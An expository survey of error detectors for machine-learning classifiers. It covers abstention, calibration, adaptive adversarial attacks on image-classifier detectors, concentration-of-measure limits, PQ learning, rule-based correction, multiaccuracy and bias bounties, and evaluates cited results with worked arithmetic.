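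Sampling error affects a corrector when it learns from few cases, as well as when the owner tests it. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) proves that, for the hardest distributions, any method that uses *n* cases to learn when to abstain must abstain more often than the ideal rule. The excess is at least of order √(*d*/*n*), where *d* measures the flexibility of the family of rules. Halving the excess takes four times as many cases. A corrector may learn faster on ordinary data.

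### Calibration that leaves the ranking alone

Rabanser and Papernot tested the causes one at a time. On artificial points forming two interlocking crescents, they tried four noise levels from 0.1 to 1.5 and found that more noise lowered accuracy at a given coverage. They found the same effect with photographs whose labels people disputed, comparing the 10%, 25% and 50% most disputed images in relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. The gap was smaller for more capable networks. It widened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and when a cancer detector received images from a different hospital.

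The CIFAR-100 experiments compared four scores for each of three network designs. Temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides every logit by the same number, greatly reduced calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which revises doubtful labels during training, helped slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, though with the simplest design the gap still averaged 6.5 percentage points over all coverage levels. Averaging can also change the answers, so some of its benefit may not come from better ranking. An owner who cannot retrain the base classifier cannot use self-adaptive training or averaging.

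Like Platt scaling, any calibration method that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the gap unchanged. With two labels, temperature scaling always keeps the order. With three or more, it can occasionally reverse a pair. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one case and (0, −0.1, −3) for another:

| Temperature | Top probability, first case | Top probability, second case |
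|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 |

They expect such reversals to be too rare to matter much. Histogram binning can make selection worse because it gives all the cases in a group the same score, as Sammut's cells do.

One practical test for ranking error is to train a corrector and compare it with the classifier's own confidence. If the corrector does better, the confidence ranking has room to improve. If it doesn't, the ranking may be close to the best possible, or the corrector may be too weak or have too little data.

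### What weak ranking costs

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that language models persistently struggle to rank their right answers above their wrong ones by confidence. In the studies they review, a model's confidence separates right from wrong factual answers with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce errors to 5% when its AUROC was 0.71, and about 28% when it was 0.85. The share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

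The share of right answers that must be withheld to reach a target error rate depends on the shape of the simulated score distributions as well as on AUROC. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, reaching a 5% error rate among accepted answers would mean withholding about 94% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 46% at 0.85. An owner therefore needs the full curve of accuracy against coverage to know how many right answers a target would withhold.

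Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be unable in principle to separate all their errors from their knowledge. Their evidence is the performance of existing detectors, which cannot establish such a limit, and several of the studies concern older models such as GPT-4. The conjecture also covers only models without external tools. A corrector that can look up the answer has information that the model's confidence may not reflect.

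## Errors chosen by an attacker

The hit rate of even the best corrector for ordinary data is an average over errors that occur by chance. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs and its corrector catches 80% of those errors, 1% of inputs are misclassified and accepted. An ordinary user encounters such an input about once in 100 tries, but an attacker can search for one and submit it every time.

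With images, the search usually starts from a picture that the system classifies correctly. The attacker alters it slightly until the classifier gives a wrong label, and the result is called an adversarial example. A common limit is 8/255, meaning each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output, shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that favours a wrong label, and repeat. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also tries to lower the corrector's error score.

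Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, ran adaptive attacks on four standard detectors for a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, two using the network's outputs and two using its hidden activity. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the detectors accepted 98% to 100% of the altered images that fooled the network. The network's top probability had an AUROC of 2.7%, meaning that an altered image was scored as safer than an ordinary one about 97% of the time. On the same dataset and type of network, Gogulapati found that this score detected ordinary errors with an AUROC of 92%.

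### Turning a detector into a classifier

Noticing that someone has altered an image might seem easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two tasks are closely linked. He treats the classifier and its corrector as one system, which is robust on an input *x* for changes up to size ε if

- it accepts *x* and labels it correctly, and
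- for every input within ε of *x*, it either gives the right label or flags the input.

From such a system, he builds a classifier that never abstains and withstands changes up to ε/2. It handles an input *z* as follows:

1. If the system accepts *z*, return the system's label.
2. If the system flags *z*, search the inputs within ε/2 of *z* for any that the system accepts, and return the label of that input.
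3. If there are none, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the system is robust on *x* and an attacker has moved *x* to *z*, a distance of at most ε/2. If the system accepts *z*, its label is right, because *z* is within ε of *x*. If it flags *z*, the search must succeed, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *z* and the system accepts *x*. The search may instead find some other accepted input, *u*. But by the triangle inequality,

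distance from *x* to *u* ≤ distance from *x* to *z* + distance from *z* to *u* ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the system's label for *u* is also right. The new classifier therefore withstands changes up to ε/2 on every input where the system withstood changes up to ε.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

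He also proves a converse. Given a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2, the owner can flag any input within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. The resulting system withstands changes up to ε. The proof requires a point halfway between the original and the altered input, which exists for the usual ways of measuring changes to images but not for every distance measure. The system also flags ordinary inputs close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered images may fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

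### Why the search is impractical

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If ε is 8/255, the search can change each value by up to 4 in either direction, which gives nine options per value and about 10²⁹³¹ possible images. The inputs that a neural network accepts do not form a simple shape, so no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted input.

The theorem therefore does not give owners a usable classifier. It also does not show that robust detection is impossible, since human vision suggests that robust classification is possible. Finally, it does not rule out a fast robust detector, even if every robust classifier is slow.

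But the construction needs no extra training data, so any limit that a shortage of data places on robust classification also applies to detection at twice the distance. Tramèr argues that data is the more likely bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, researchers can already train networks that resist attacks on all their training images but not on new ones. He concludes that anyone who reports a very robust detector is implicitly reporting a very robust, though slow, classifier.

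### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used this argument to check the published results of 14 detectors. For most of them, he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting the classifier's error rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. One CIFAR-10 system had rates of 5%, 20% and 19%, which left at least 56%. He then compared each figure with the best result for an ordinary classifier at half the distance. Some of his comparisons are:

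| Dataset | Largest change, ε | Accuracy the detector implies at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | length 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per value | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 per value | 7% | 5% |

"Length" is the Euclidean length of the whole change, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. A change of length 8.9 is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could replace an image of one digit with an image of another.

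Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known. In a few cases the margin was only a few points, but in most it was large enough to make the original result hard to believe. The main reason for these implausible results is that most of the researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which were not designed to avoid detection. Stronger attacks later defeated several of the detectors.

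Certified defences have a mathematical proof that no attack within the limit can succeed, so their figures do not depend on how well they were tested. The best certified classifier Tramèr lists withstood changes of 4/255 on 39% of CIFAR-10 images, and a certified detector withstood changes of 8/255 on 37%. These similar rates fit his view that allowing a system to flag inputs roughly doubles the distance it can withstand.

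### Robust accuracy in 2026

Most robust classifiers come from adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 such models from RobustBench, a public ranking that attacks every model in the same way. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of images attacked with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. On ImageNet, the best model scored 78.8% on ordinary images and 62.1% under attacks limited to 4/255. On average, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models ranked under these limits were about eight percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than standard networks of the same or a similar design.

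An owner who cannot replace the base classifier can train a robust corrector instead. Vashagh and Razavi-Far copied the base classifier and trained the copy to recover the true label from images designed to fool both networks. The corrector flags the base classifier's answer when the copy gives that answer too little probability. On CIFAR-10, it still accepted 57% of successful attacks within 8/255, compared with 98% or more for the standard detectors. Without the adversarial training, the copy accepted 99.8%.

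This system's robust accuracy is about 30% by Tramèr's formula. The result is plausible because it implies a classifier with only 30% accuracy at 4/255, where real classifiers had already reached 79%. Each attack targeted a specific wrong label, and an attacker willing to accept any wrong label might succeed more often.

The corrector did much worse against attacks limited by the overall length of the change, accepting 96% of them on CIFAR-10. These attacks could be larger as well as different in kind, because the limit was a length of 3.0, while changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a length of only about 1.7. STL-10 has larger images, so 8/255 allows a longer change there, and the corrector accepted only 38% of the length-limited attacks.

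Using a robust classifier as the corrector might work better. The owner could flag every answer on which the base classifier and the best RobustBench model disagree. The robust model classifies 75% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a wrong answer could go unflagged on at most about 25% of them. It misclassifies about 6% of ordinary images, so at most about 6% would cause false alarms. These limits hold only if no stronger attack exists. The robust model is also much larger than Vashagh and Razavi-Far's corrector.

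### Errors close to almost every input

Measure concentration, which makes it easy to cut off a single random point, can also work against the defender. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose the sphere has radius 1 in *n* dimensions, and that a share *s* of all inputs are undetected errors, meaning that the classifier gets them wrong and the corrector accepts them. The attacker's distance to the nearest one follows from four steps:

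1. Of all sets with share *s*, the one farthest from the average point is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. A cap is therefore the best case for the defender.
2. Measure every point's position along the line from the sphere's centre to the middle of the cap. In high dimensions, these positions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*.
3. The cap begins at *t*/√*n*, where *t* is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share *s* in the tail. For 5%, *t* is 1.645, and for 1% it is 2.326.
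4. A typical point has a position near 0, so it lies about *t*/√*n* from the cap. A tenth of all points lie more than 1.28 standard deviations away on the far side, so an attacker who can move inputs by (*t* + 1.28)/√*n* can reach an undetected error from 90% of inputs.

In 500 dimensions, this gives:

| Undetected errors | Distance from a typical input | Distance that works for 90% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
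| 5% | 0.074 | 0.131 |
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.161 |
| 0.05% | 0.147 | 0.204 |

A corrector that cuts undetected errors from 5% to 1% therefore lengthens the distance needed for 90% of inputs by only about a quarter. The typical distance grows by about 40%. To double it, the corrector would have to cut undetected errors a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%. All of these distances are small, since two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart.

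Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on a task with two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million test points, yet their attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. A cap containing one in 10 million of that sphere's points would be about 0.23 from a typical point on the sphere. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

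Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any concentrated space. Suppose that, for every set containing at least half of all inputs, at most a share α(*b*) of inputs lie farther than *b* from that set. If errors make up more than a share α(*b*) of inputs, then more than half of all inputs lie within *b* of an error. Otherwise, at least half of all inputs would lie farther than *b* from every error. The errors would then all lie farther than *b* from these inputs, which is a contradiction because at most a share α(*b*) of inputs can.

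For many standard high-dimensional distributions, this gives an upper limit on the distance that grows roughly with √ln(1/*s*). Cutting *s* from 5% to 1% raises that limit by about 24%. Concentration guarantees that these nearby errors exist, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that an attacker can find them in reasonable computing time when the parts of an input are independent.

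### Whether real images are concentrated

Real images seem to be much less concentrated than points on a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set containing 1% of images at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of images had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the images therefore allows errors about five times farther away than this network's.

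In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method for measuring this. They look for a set that contains a given share of the images and that an attacker can reach from as few other images as possible. If an attacker can reach even the best such set from nearly every image, then every classifier that gets that share of images wrong is vulnerable. In most of their tests, the best trained models were far less robust than this limit allows.

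A later method found even better sets. According to *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), concentration would allow a CIFAR-10 classifier to withstand changes of 8/255 on 93.7% of images, compared with 75.3% for the best RobustBench model. The paper concludes that concentration is not an important reason existing image classifiers are vulnerable.

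That limit may be too generous because it is calculated from a freely chosen error set, and it may be impossible to train a classifier that makes only those errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses people's disagreements about CIFAR-10 labels to restrict the choice to more realistic error sets, which can only lower the limit. Still, the small distances in the sphere model show what can go wrong in high dimensions and don't predict what will happen with a particular image classifier.

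### Stable and unstable networks that look alike

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* that test accuracy may not reveal whether small changes to an input can fool a network. They construct tasks for which two networks of the same design both classify all the training and test data correctly, yet one is stable on all of these data and the other is unstable on nearly half. The two networks' weights can be almost identical.

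The unstable network outputs 1 inside a high-dimensional cube and 0 outside it, and about half of the data lie on the cube's corners. At a corner, a small random change stays inside the cube only if it moves inward in every one of the *n* dimensions, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ, so almost any small change flips the output. The stable network uses a slightly larger cube, so the same points lie safely inside.

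The error count doesn't reveal this instability, but a single tiny random change to each test input almost certainly would. Another part of the theorem describes a harder problem, where a network is stable on every input the owner has checked but unstable on a rare future one. In the rarest case, the chance of drawing such an input is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of dimensions. With 30 dimensions, that is about one in 2 billion, so the owner would have to check billions of inputs to have a good chance of finding one. With a few hundred dimensions, no feasible amount of checking would be enough.

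Such a rare failure hardly matters in ordinary use, but it does if an attacker knows where to look. The theorem does not establish how easily one could find it. The results are also about specially constructed data, so they do not show how common these problems are in real networks.

*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves a stronger result for a different set of tasks. For these tasks, every accurate network of a given fixed size is unstable on some of the data, although a stable and accurate network of another size exists. The 2023 paper presents its findings as a reason to develop methods for correcting AI systems, but a corrector that is itself a trained network can have the same hidden instabilities.

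### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Some guarantees hold even against an attacker who can submit any input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser et al., 2020) introduced a setting called PQ learning, in which the learner gets *n* labelled examples from an ordinary distribution, *P*, and *n* unlabelled test inputs from another distribution, *Q*. An attacker may choose *Q* knowing *P*, the true labelling rule and the learning algorithm. The learner may abstain, but it must rarely do so on *P* and must rarely give wrong answers on *Q*.

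The Rejectron algorithm starts with a classifier *h* that fits all the labelled examples. It then looks for another classifier that agrees with *h* on every labelled example but disagrees with *h* on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two classifiers disagree. It repeats the search on the inputs it still accepts until no such classifier is left.

When the algorithm stops, *h* can be wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs it accepts. The true rule also fits all the labelled examples, so if it disagreed with *h* more often than that, the search could have continued. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. None of the rejected regions contains a labelled example, so each probably covers at most roughly *d*/*n* of *P*, where *d* measures how flexible the family of rules is. Together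 they cover at most about *d*/(ε*n*). Setting this equal to ε makes both the error rate on *Q* and the abstention rate on *P* roughly √(*d*/*n*), apart from logarithmic factors.

Suppose the true rule labels every number above some unknown cut-off as 1 and every other number as 0. The examples include numbers up to 3, labelled 0, and numbers from 5 upwards, labelled 1. Rejectron may abstain on a test input of 4, because 4 is above some of the cut-offs that fit the examples and below others. It accepts an input of 1,000, even though no example is close to it, because every cut-off that fits the examples labels it 1. If the true label changed back to 0 above 100, that answer would be wrong and the guarantee would not apply.

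The guarantee requires the true rule to belong to a known family and the labels to be free of noise. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that when an attacker picks the test inputs, learning is impossible unless their labels are connected to the training labels in some way. The learner also needs to see a batch of test inputs before answering, and *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved this requirement unavoidable. A corrector that must judge each input as it arrives, with no earlier sample from the attacker, does not have such a batch.

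The algorithm may also abstain on every input from *Q*, so an attacker who cannot cause many wrong answers could still overwhelm the people who handle flagged cases. The limit applies to the share of wrong answers in a batch, which means a few attacks can still succeed.

Rejectron is hard to use with large neural networks. If *d* is in the millions, Rejectron guarantees nothing without many millions of labelled examples. Each round also requires a search through the whole family of rules. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reports that, in computational difficulty, PQ learning lies between ordinary learning with noise-free labels and learning with arbitrary noise, which is intractable for many families. An owner could apply the rejection steps to a fixed base classifier, but the proof would hold only if that classifier made no errors on the labelled examples.

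## When a corrector makes the whole system more reliable

When errors occur by chance, a little algebra shows whether a corrector helps. Suppose the system withholds every flagged answer. The accepted error rate is lower than the base classifier's error rate if

*e*(1 − *h*) / (*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)) < *e*

For any error rate between 0 and 1, this simplifies to

*h* > *a*

Abstaining therefore lowers the accepted error rate exactly when the corrector flags a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. A corrector can meet this condition and still barely help. If the base classifier is wrong 5% of the time, and the corrector flags 6% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, the accepted error rate falls only to 4.95%.

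Flags also cost something, such as a person's time or a delay. If each flag costs *C* and each accepted error costs *L*, the corrector saves money when

*eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*a*) > *C*/*L*

The left side is the share of flags that fall on real errors. Chow's rule applies the same kind of test to each case separately. With the earlier costs of $1 for a check and $20 for an error, more than 5% of flags must fall on real errors. The pottery corrector caught about 90% of errors, but it was worth using only if those errors cost enough to justify withholding 82% of the answers.

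Replacing flagged answers is harder to justify. If the fallback is right on a share *r* of flagged cases, the system as a whole makes fewer errors only if

*r* > 1 − (share of flags that are real errors)

The right side is the base classifier's accuracy on the flagged cases, so the fallback has to be more accurate than the base classifier on those cases. The fallback's accuracy on other cases doesn't matter.

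### Why better classifiers are harder to correct

Take a corrector with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and attach it to two base classifiers. For every 10,000 answers:

| | 5% error rate | 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Right answers flagged | 475 | about 498 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 46% | 7% |
| Accuracy the fallback must exceed on flagged cases | 54% | 93% |

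A fallback that is right on 90% of flagged cases would cut the weaker classifier's error rate from 5% to about 1.9%, but raise the better classifier's from 0.5% to about 0.64%.

The difference arises because the fallback replaces some of the classifier's correct answers with wrong ones. If it does this in 5% of the wrongly flagged cases, it adds about 24 or 25 errors for either classifier. To offset these, it has to fix only 6% of the 400 errors caught with the weaker classifier, but more than 60% of the 40 caught with the better one.

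Abstaining can still save money. If a check costs $1 and an error costs $20, the corrector saves about $7,100 per 10,000 answers with the weaker classifier and about $260 with the better one. But for 46% of flags to still be real errors when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the false-alarm rate would also have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. The builder would have a tenth as many errors to learn from, and the errors that remain may be the ones that look most like right answers. The ETH pedestrian filter had this problem, cancelling far more true detections than false ones.

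### Error-detecting rules

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, prove similar conditions, one label at a time, for correctors made of logical rules. A detection rule withdraws a predicted label if some warning condition holds, and a correction rule supplies a different label. In their example, a classifier predicts both a car's make and the maker's country. If it predicts "Toyota" and "US" for the same car, a detection rule can withdraw "Toyota".

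Let *P* be the label's precision, the share of "Toyota" predictions that are right. Let *s* be the share of those predictions for which the condition holds, and *q* the share of these that are wrong. Withdrawing them changes the precision by

*s*/(1 − *s*) × (*q* − (1 − *P*))

Precision therefore rises if and only if the error rate under the condition is higher than the label's usual error rate. This is *h* > *a* again, restricted to one label. The proof does not assume that the condition and the errors are independent.

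The cost is lower recall, the share of real Toyotas that the classifier identifies. If recall starts at *R*, it falls by

(1 − *q*) × *s* × *R*/*P*

Suppose there are 1,200 real Toyotas, and the classifier labels 1,000 cars "Toyota", 900 of them correctly. The condition holds for 50 of the 1,000, and the rule withdraws those labels. Of the 50, 30 are wrong, an error rate of 60% compared with 10% overall, so precision rises from 90% to 92.6%. The other 20 are correct, so recall falls from 75% to 73.3%.

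Another theorem shows that relabelling cannot raise a label's precision if the share of relabelled cases that truly belong to that label is no higher than its existing precision. Suppose that of the 50 suspect cars, 18 are Dodges, 12 are Fords and 20 really are Toyotas, as first predicted. "Dodge" is the best replacement label, but it is right for only 36% of the cars. If "Dodge" predictions are normally right 85% of the time, adding these cars makes them less reliable. Overall accuracy also falls, because relabelling corrects the 18 Dodges but mislabels the 20 Toyotas.

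The theorem concerns the new label's precision, which can fall even when accuracy rises. If 25 of the 50 cars were Dodges, relabelling all 50 as "Dodge" would increase the total number of correct answers by five but lower the precision of "Dodge".

The difference between detecting and correcting errors is clearest with two labels. If a classifier's precision is 90%, a condition under which 30% of its answers are wrong is good enough for withholding those answers, but reversing them would help only if more than half were wrong.

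Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, tested such rules on neural networks that use GPS tracks to tell whether someone is walking, cycling, driving, or taking a bus or train. Some conditions came from extra classifiers, each trained to recognize one kind of travel. Another was a speed above a limit set from the training data. The learning procedure kept adding the condition that caught the most errors, as long as recall stayed within a chosen limit. The results were:

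| Network | Flags that were real errors | Errors flagged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 98.7% | 98.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| LRCN | 99.6% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| LRCN with added attention | 99.9% | 94.1% | 75.1% | 76.3% |

The rules found nearly all of the CNN's errors but did not improve its accuracy. Shakarian and colleagues attribute such results to the lack of a good replacement label, but that can't be the whole explanation here. If the detection scores applied to the same test data as the accuracy figures, choosing at random among the other four labels would repair about a quarter of the flagged errors and raise accuracy by nearly six percentage points.

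The learning procedure may have been too strict. It discards a correction rule unless the rule is right more often than existing predictions of the new label, which is far more than improving accuracy requires. The detection scores may also come from easier data than the accuracy figures.

### Turning an error pattern into a better classifier

A pattern in a classifier's errors can be used to improve the classifier if it also shows how to correct the predictions. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) looks for such patterns in classifiers with two labels, 0 and 1. It uses the residual, which is the predicted probability of label 1 minus the true label. If the residuals in a group average 0.2, the predicted probabilities for that group are too high by 0.2 on average and should be lowered.

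Their method needs only the classifier's outputs and a small set of labelled cases:

1. Train a simple model, called the auditor, to predict the residual from a case's features.
2. Multiply the auditor's prediction by the true residual for each case, and average the products.
3. If the average is above a chosen tolerance, shift the probabilities in the opposite direction to the predicted residuals.
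4. Repeat, ideally with fresh data, until the auditor finds no pattern above the tolerance.

They tested this on a network that classifies faces as male or female. It was 98.4% accurate on pictures like those in its training set but did worse on two other collections, LFW+a and PPB. The auditor did not receive anyone's race or gender. The error rates were:

| Group | LFW+a before | LFW+a after | PPB before | PPB after |
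|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| All | 5.4% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 3.9% |

On LFW+a, the method made the network worse for men, who made up 79% of the pictures. On a test set of 6,880 faces, the error rates for women and men work out to about 170 fewer errors on women and about 136 more on men. The overall error rate would then be about 4.9%, not the published 4.1%, so the benefit was probably smaller than reported. On PPB, the gains for women far outweighed the losses for men, and errors among dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%.

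Kim, Ghorbani and Zou say their method does no harm to groups on which the classifier is already accurate. Their theorem, however, allows a group's error rate to triple and then rise by a further margin. They consider this worst case very pessimistic, but the error rate for men on LFW+a more than quadrupled.

Retraining the network's last two layers on the same data did better than auditing, with overall error rates of 3.8% on LFW+a and 2.2% on PPB, but it requires access to the network's weights. Auditing did better when labelled pictures were especially scarce.

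*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes paying outsiders for each improvement they find to a classifier. An outsider must submit a rule that picks out a group of cases and a model that does better than the current classifier on that group. Requiring a better model excludes groups that are simply hard, such as faces hidden behind other objects.

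The owner then uses the new model for that group and the old classifier for everything else. If the group makes up a share μ of all cases and the new model's error rate there is lower by Δ, the overall error rate falls by μΔ. An improvement of 5 percentage points on a tenth of cases lowers the overall error rate by half a point. A classifier with a 5% error rate can receive at most ten improvements of that size, since its error rate can't fall below zero. A later change could raise the error rate in a group where an earlier one had lowered it, but a refined version of the method prevents this, apart from small statistical errors.

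The owner must also check that an improvement is real and not a chance fit to the test data. This is harder when many people submit proposals and adapt them to earlier results. To check 1,000 proposals for gains of one percentage point with 95% confidence, the worst-case formula requires about 690 million labelled cases. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that a method that adds noise needs fewer, about a tenth as many in this example. Even so, most owners would have to rely on much weaker guarantees.

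Another model can outperform the current classifier on some group of cases if and only if the current classifier is not Bayes-optimal. Suppose that, in one group, label A is right 60% of the time and label B 40%, and the available features can't be used to separate the two kinds of case. The Bayes classifier predicts A and is wrong 40% of the time. A corrector can flag the group as risky and withhold those predictions, which lowers the error rate among accepted predictions if the classifier is wrong less often on other cases. But replacing A with B would raise the group's error rate to 60%.

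A classifier can be improved only if there is a group of cases in which some other label is right more often than the classifier's answer, so predictable errors alone don't prove that a better classifier is possible. If no such group exists, a fallback can help only by using new information, such as another medical test. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that if many people try and fail to improve the classifier's predictions for a group, the classifier's owner should collect better data about that group.

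### A two-stage system for medical images

In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) built a corrector that changes only the answers it flags as possible dangerous errors. They define a dangerous error as confusing benign with malignant tissue, and a milder error as confusing two benign conditions or two malignant ones.

The base classifier is a ResNet-50 network. Two boosted decision tree models take its output probabilities as input. The first predicts whether the network's answer is wrong. If so, the second predicts whether the error is dangerous. If both predictions are positive, the system switches from a benign label to the most probable malignant one, or vice versa. Otherwise it keeps the original answer.

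They tested the system on photographs of skin lesions from ISIC 2018 and on microscope images of prostate tissue from SICAPv2:

| | ISIC before | ISIC after | SICAPv2 before | SICAPv2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,198 | 1,262 | 1,452 | 1,468 |
| Benign called malignant | 153 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| Malignant called benign | 67 | 70 | 136 | 115 |
| All dangerous errors | 220 | 145 | 191 | 167 |
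| Milder errors | 94 | 105 | 479 | 487 |

Dangerous errors fell by 34.1% on ISIC and 12.57% on SICAPv2, while milder errors rose slightly on both. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates consider this rise a good sign, because some dangerous errors had become milder ones.

On ISIC, however, the whole improvement came from correcting benign lesions that the network had called malignant. The number of malignant lesions called benign rose from 67 to 70. A change of three could be chance, but the system did not reduce missed cancers. If missing a cancer is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm, the three extra misses outweigh the 78 false alarms avoided. The SICAPv2 result is more reassuring, since the system called 21 fewer malignant images benign.

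The error detector was weak. Its published scores imply that it caught about 39% of errors on ISIC and only about 10% on SICAPv2, where roughly half of the answers it flagged were correct. One likely reason is that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained it on the network's outputs for its own training images, where a network tends to be unusually confident. The model that recognized dangerous errors was much better, which helps explain how the system could still make more repairs than mistakes.

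They also trained a ResNet-50 only to distinguish benign from malignant lesions. On ISIC, it was 89.4% accurate, compared with 90.4% for the two-stage system. A simpler comparison would be to add up the original network's probabilities for all the malignant labels and call the lesion malignant if the total exceeds a threshold. The paper does not report this test. An owner could also adjust the threshold to balance missed cancers against false alarms directly.

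### When the data change

All these calculations assume that the corrector's rates stay the same in use. Even if they do, the accepted error rate can rise. Suppose new conditions raise the base classifier's error rate from 5% to 25%, while the corrector still flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The accepted error rate rises from 1.1% to 6.6%.

The corrector's own rates often get worse as well, by an amount that depends on the signal it uses. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how well various scores pick out the errors of image networks on corrupted pictures, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs. The top probability held up well for a vision transformer. Probes that read the hidden states of language models lose much more. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tests probes that detect mistakes in the commands a language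 model sends to other software, and moves them between two datasets. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* does the same for a detector of false claims that two language models both accept. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, vision transformer | 0.878 | 0.854 |
| Probe for faulty commands | 0.92–0.98 | 0.70–0.75 at best |
| Detector of shared errors | 0.82 | 0.64–0.66 |

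An error probe can lose nearly all of its usefulness on questions that differ from its training data. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe trained on mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge.

Feature distances can also fail badly. In Shin and Kim's tests, one standard distance had an average AUROC of 0.81 on a ConvNeXt network but only 0.42 on the vision transformer, which is worse than guessing. Their method combines the top probability with a distance to training images of the predicted class. It was almost never worse than the top probability alone, but it raised the average AUROC by only about 0.009 on a network whose top probability was a relatively poor guide, and by less than 0.001 on the vision transformer.

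A detector's AUROC may be lower on new data because the errors there are harder for any detector to find, even if the detector has transferred well. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) therefore compares a probe's score on new data with its score on the original data and with the score of a probe trained on the new data. If the original probe scores almost as well as the one trained on the new data, retraining would improve it little.

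The error rates in that study ranged from 6.2% to 71.5%. If a corrector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 51% of its flags would be real errors at the lowest error rate and 98% at the highest. A fallback could therefore be useful on one dataset and harmful on another, even if the corrector had the same hit and false-alarm rates on both.

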